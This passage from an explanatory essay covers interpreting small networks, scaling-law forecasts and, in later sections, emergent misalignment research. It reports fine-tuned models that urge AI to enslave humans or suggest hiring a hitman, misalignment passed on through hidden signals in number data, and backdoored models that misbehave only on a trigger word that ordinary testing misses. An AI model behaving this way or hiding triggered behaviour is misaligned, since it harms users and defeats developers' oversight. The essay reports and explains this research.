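| Use more of the explanation to avoid most of those checks | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The second proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than the first and gives up less than five percentage points. The third gives up far more, although the networks are the same. An explanation always leaves out some small irregularities in the weights, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the most harmful way. Gross and colleagues found that these worst cases grow quickly from one part of a network to the next, even when the irregularities are small. This is a serious obstacle for larger networks, which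 have many more parts.

### Very small networks that nobody fully understands

ARC sets a demanding standard for explaining why a network performs well. The explanation should let someone estimate the network's accuracy from its weights, without testing it on examples.

The trained network with ten weights meets this standard. In each of six regions of possible inputs, its choice depends on whether a₀x₀ is larger than a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers in the list and the weights determine a₀ and a₁. In four of the regions, any difference between a₀ and a₁ favours the right answer. In the other two they should be equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes there when x₀ and x₁ are nearly equal. A short calculation using this difference gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which matches the measured rate. Testing would have taken tens of thousands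 of examples to give an equally good estimate.

Checking regions one at a time soon becomes impractical because their number can grow exponentially with the length of the list. For lists of three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and believes it more or less understands a network with 32 weights that is right 98.5 per cent of the time. For lists of ten numbers, it put substantial effort into a network with 432 weights that is right 95.3 per cent of the time, but has not fully understood it.

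The 432-weight network has sixteen *neurons*, meaning that its memory h holds sixteen numbers. Some of them are easy to interpret. One holds roughly the largest number seen before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. For the list 3, 7, 5, they behave like this:

| Latest number | Largest before it | Amount by which it is larger |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
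| 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 |

Three more neurons use these two to calculate similar quantities, such as the largest number when one recent entry is left out. The other eleven are more densely connected, and ARC has matched few of them to any clear role. It also has not worked out how the errors in its approximations add up. ARC used the same ideas to build a network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate, but it cannot calculate from the trained network's weights how often that network will succeed. In August 2026 ARC's Jacob Hilton was still presenting such networks as a challenge, in a talk called *Miniature mathematical mysteries*.

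The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The adding network has about 500 times as many weights as this one, but its task has a neat mathematical structure and its explanation does not have to meet ARC's standard.

| Network | Weights | What the explanation achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Second-largest of two numbers | 10 | Gives the error rate almost exactly |
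| Second-largest of three | 32 | Estimates accuracy about as efficiently as testing does |
| Second-largest of ten | 432 | Describes 5 of the 16 neurons, with no adequate estimate of accuracy |
| Largest of four | 8,320 | Proves at least 95 per cent accuracy much more cheaply than testing every input |
| Addition with 113 | About 226,000 | Gives a formula for 95 per cent of the variation in scores |

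### Estimating average outputs without running the network

A network's average output can sometimes be predicted without knowing what each neuron is for. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies how to predict this average over random inputs for networks whose weights are random, as they are before training starts.

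A neuron's average output can sometimes be calculated exactly, without running it on samples. If its input follows the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and relu replaces negative values with 0, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 random samples instead would typically give an error of about 0.006.

Neurons in later layers receive sums of many earlier outputs. These sums follow the bell curve only approximately and are correlated with one another. Without running the network on any input, Wu and colleagues calculate the averages and correlations for one layer, along with corrections for departures from the bell curve, and use them to calculate the same quantities for the next layer.

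In networks with 256 neurons in each layer, their best methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center and the contest organiser AIcrowd offered $100,000 in prizes for better methods, using an eight-layer network as their example.

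The methods are most useful for rare events. Sampling 5,695 inputs will usually miss an event that happens once in 570,000, but Wu and colleagues could estimate such probabilities with a typical error of less than 30 per cent, using similar computing power. Knowing the structure of a rare event can help even more. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a network that produces some output only if three independent conditions all hold. If each condition holds for one input in a million, all three hold for one in 10¹⁸. Sampling the output directly would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, whereas estimating each probability separately and multiplying them takes about three million.

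None of this works yet for trained networks, whose weights are far from random. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training may create particular departures from the bell curve that matter a great deal. Applying the method to trained networks would require a way to identify which departures to track. Wu and colleagues conjecture that such calculations can always do at least as well as sampling if we know how training selected the weights. They call this conjecture bold because it implies that we could estimate how often one chess network will beat another without having them play.

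### What developers can forecast from scale

Developers can also predict some things about a model before training it, when there are no trained weights to read. They can most reliably predict its *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. If the model gives the actual token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and developers average this over a large amount of text.

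In 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's loss falls smoothly as the computation used to train it increases. In one of their formulas the loss is proportional to C⁻⁰·⁰⁵, where C is the amount of computation, so ten times as much computation reduces the loss by about 11 per cent. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* of 2023 stated that OpenAI had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

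Loss is an average over all kinds of text, whereas people usually want to know whether a model will be able to do something in particular. In 2022 Wei, Tay and colleagues listed many tasks on which small models did little better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these *emergent abilities* and defined them as abilities that nobody could predict by extrapolating from smaller models. (This is a different idea from Bedau's weak emergence, which concerns derivation from a system's rules.)

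Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the jumps often come from the way researchers score the tasks. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and counts as correct only if all of them are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰:

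| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The first column improves steadily, while the second seems to jump suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the jump often disappears when the measure gives partial credit.

This explains many of the jumps, but the forecasting problem remains. A program with one wrong token may not run at all, so users often care about the second column. Forecasting it requires knowing p very accurately, since raising p from 95 to 99 per cent more than doubles the success rate.

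Grokking also shows that scoring does not explain every sudden change. The adding network's loss on unseen pairs stayed high for a long time and then dropped suddenly, even though loss gives partial credit. Nanda and colleagues found that the network had been making gradual progress. When they kept only the five important frequencies, its loss began to fall well before the sudden drop. Tracking this measure would have given a warning, but calculating it required knowing which frequencies mattered, and the researchers learned that by studying a network whose loss had already dropped.

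The dispute has since moved from whether jumps are real to how often forecasts succeed. Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed published results for their 2025 paper *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance on particular tasks improved predictably in only 39 per cent of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. An accurate forecast of a model's loss therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of its performance on a new task.

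### Emergent misalignment

Some surprises concern a model's tendencies rather than its abilities. Betley, Tan and colleagues describe one in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which they found through *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no comment about it.

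The model learned to write insecure code, and did so for more than 80 per cent of new requests. It also began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. For example, it recommended that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that somebody who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. On a set of selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were *misaligned*, meaning they went against what its developers and users would want. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

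The control experiments rule out some simple explanations. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce a similar effect, so further training alone was not responsible. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code did not produce it either when the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a security class. Since the code was identical, the difference must come from what writing it implied about the assistant. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests also did not become broadly misaligned.

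In a follow-up, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) show that the effect also occurs with training data other than code. They trained GPT-4o to continue sequences of numbers, using continuations from a model instructed to be evil. The training data left out those instructions, but numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, appeared often. The newly trained model also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions were formatted like the training examples. Other researchers got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time by fine-tuning models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice.

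*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated number sequences and the researchers discarded any that contained one of 34 numbers with negative associations. Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, even though someone who read both the training code and the data would have found only ordinary-looking numbers.

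The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the model and the question. It was close to zero in weaker models and about 50 per cent in GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often when asked to write their answers as code. The 20 per cent figure therefore describes one model on a few chosen questions and is not an estimate of the share of all its answers that would be harmful.

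### Why narrow training has broad effects

Researchers have since looked for an explanation in such models' *activations*, the numbers a model calculates while processing an input. Certain patterns in these numbers correspond to recognisable themes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified patterns associated with misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona". Strengthening these patterns made a model more misaligned, and weakening them made it less so. The toxic persona pattern sometimes revealed that a training procedure was causing misalignment before the researchers could see it in the model's sampled answers.

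Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended this to four models with public weights. By strengthening single patterns, they made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. Adjusting the patterns also brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents from a collection used for training, looking for text that activated the same patterns, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

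These experiments suggest that the model already has a general representation of bad characters and that fine-tuning strengthens it. A rival explanation is that fine-tuning itself links different kinds of bad behaviour, because changing the weights for one happens to affect others. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested predictions on which the two explanations differ. Fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of bad data involved the same small set of patterns in the model, which existed before any fine-tuning. Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects also made misalignment worse. This makes sense if the model treats the examples as evidence about the kind of character it is playing, since someone who gives bad advice about medicine, money and sport is more likely to be malicious than someone who gives bad advice about only one of them.

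If the patterns behind emergent misalignment exist before fine-tuning, it may be possible to predict the effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This is promising, but they already knew which kind of behaviour to look for and had questions designed to reveal it. Nobody has shown that reading a model's activations would have led researchers to expect emergent misalignment before anyone had seen it.

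All this is much less complete than the explanation of the adding network. Researchers can identify a pattern that increases or reduces one kind of behaviour, but they can't calculate the model's answer from its weights.

### When language models deal with one another

An *agent* built on a language model may receive another agent's output as its next input, and its behaviour can then depend on the whole group. In 2025 Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. In many experiments, 24 agents played a naming game. At each turn, two agents chosen at random each picked a name from the same list, and they scored points if the names matched. Each agent could see only its own recent games and did not know that it belonged to a group.

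The groups nevertheless settled on a shared name. More surprisingly, they could favour one name over another even when an agent with no history chose between them about equally. This can happen if agents abandon one name more often than the other after a mismatch. Suppose that agents that picked A then switch to B half the time, while agents that picked B switch to A 70 per cent of the time. In 100 mismatched games, about 50 agents will switch to B and 70 will switch to A. A therefore gains about 20 users, and it keeps gaining until everyone uses it.

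Testing agents after a mismatch would reveal this bias, which would not appear if they were tested one at a time without any history. The calculation above then predicts which name will win. The prediction is easy for someone who knows how each side responds to the other, as with the two programs that drove up the price of the fly book. It is harder with real agents, which can respond to far more than a price or a name.

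Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always picked a different name. Once there were enough of them, the whole group switched. The share needed ranged from about 2 per cent of the group to 67 per cent, depending on the model, so results from one model would be a poor basis for predicting another.

Unplanned coordination also happens outside such games. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported it among about 1,200 OpenAI agents.

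### Unforeseen and unforeseeable behaviour

Nobody seems to have foreseen emergent misalignment, but it may still have been foreseeable. A behaviour is *unforeseeable* if nobody could have predicted it with the information and computing power available. The theorems about undecidable questions do not show that any behaviour described here was unforeseeable, because they concern methods that must work for every program.

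Developers can predict whether a fine-tuned model will give misaligned answers by asking it a few questions before they release it. But they often try out an idea on a small, cheap model first, and in this case that would probably have falsely reassured them, because weaker models showed almost no misalignment.

The choice of questions matters even more. Betley and colleagues also trained models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word. If the trigger appears in one message in a million, 10,000 ordinary test messages have only about a 1 per cent chance of including it. Someone who knew the trigger could predict the behaviour with a single test. The trigger is also encoded in the weights, but nobody yet has a reliable way to find it there.
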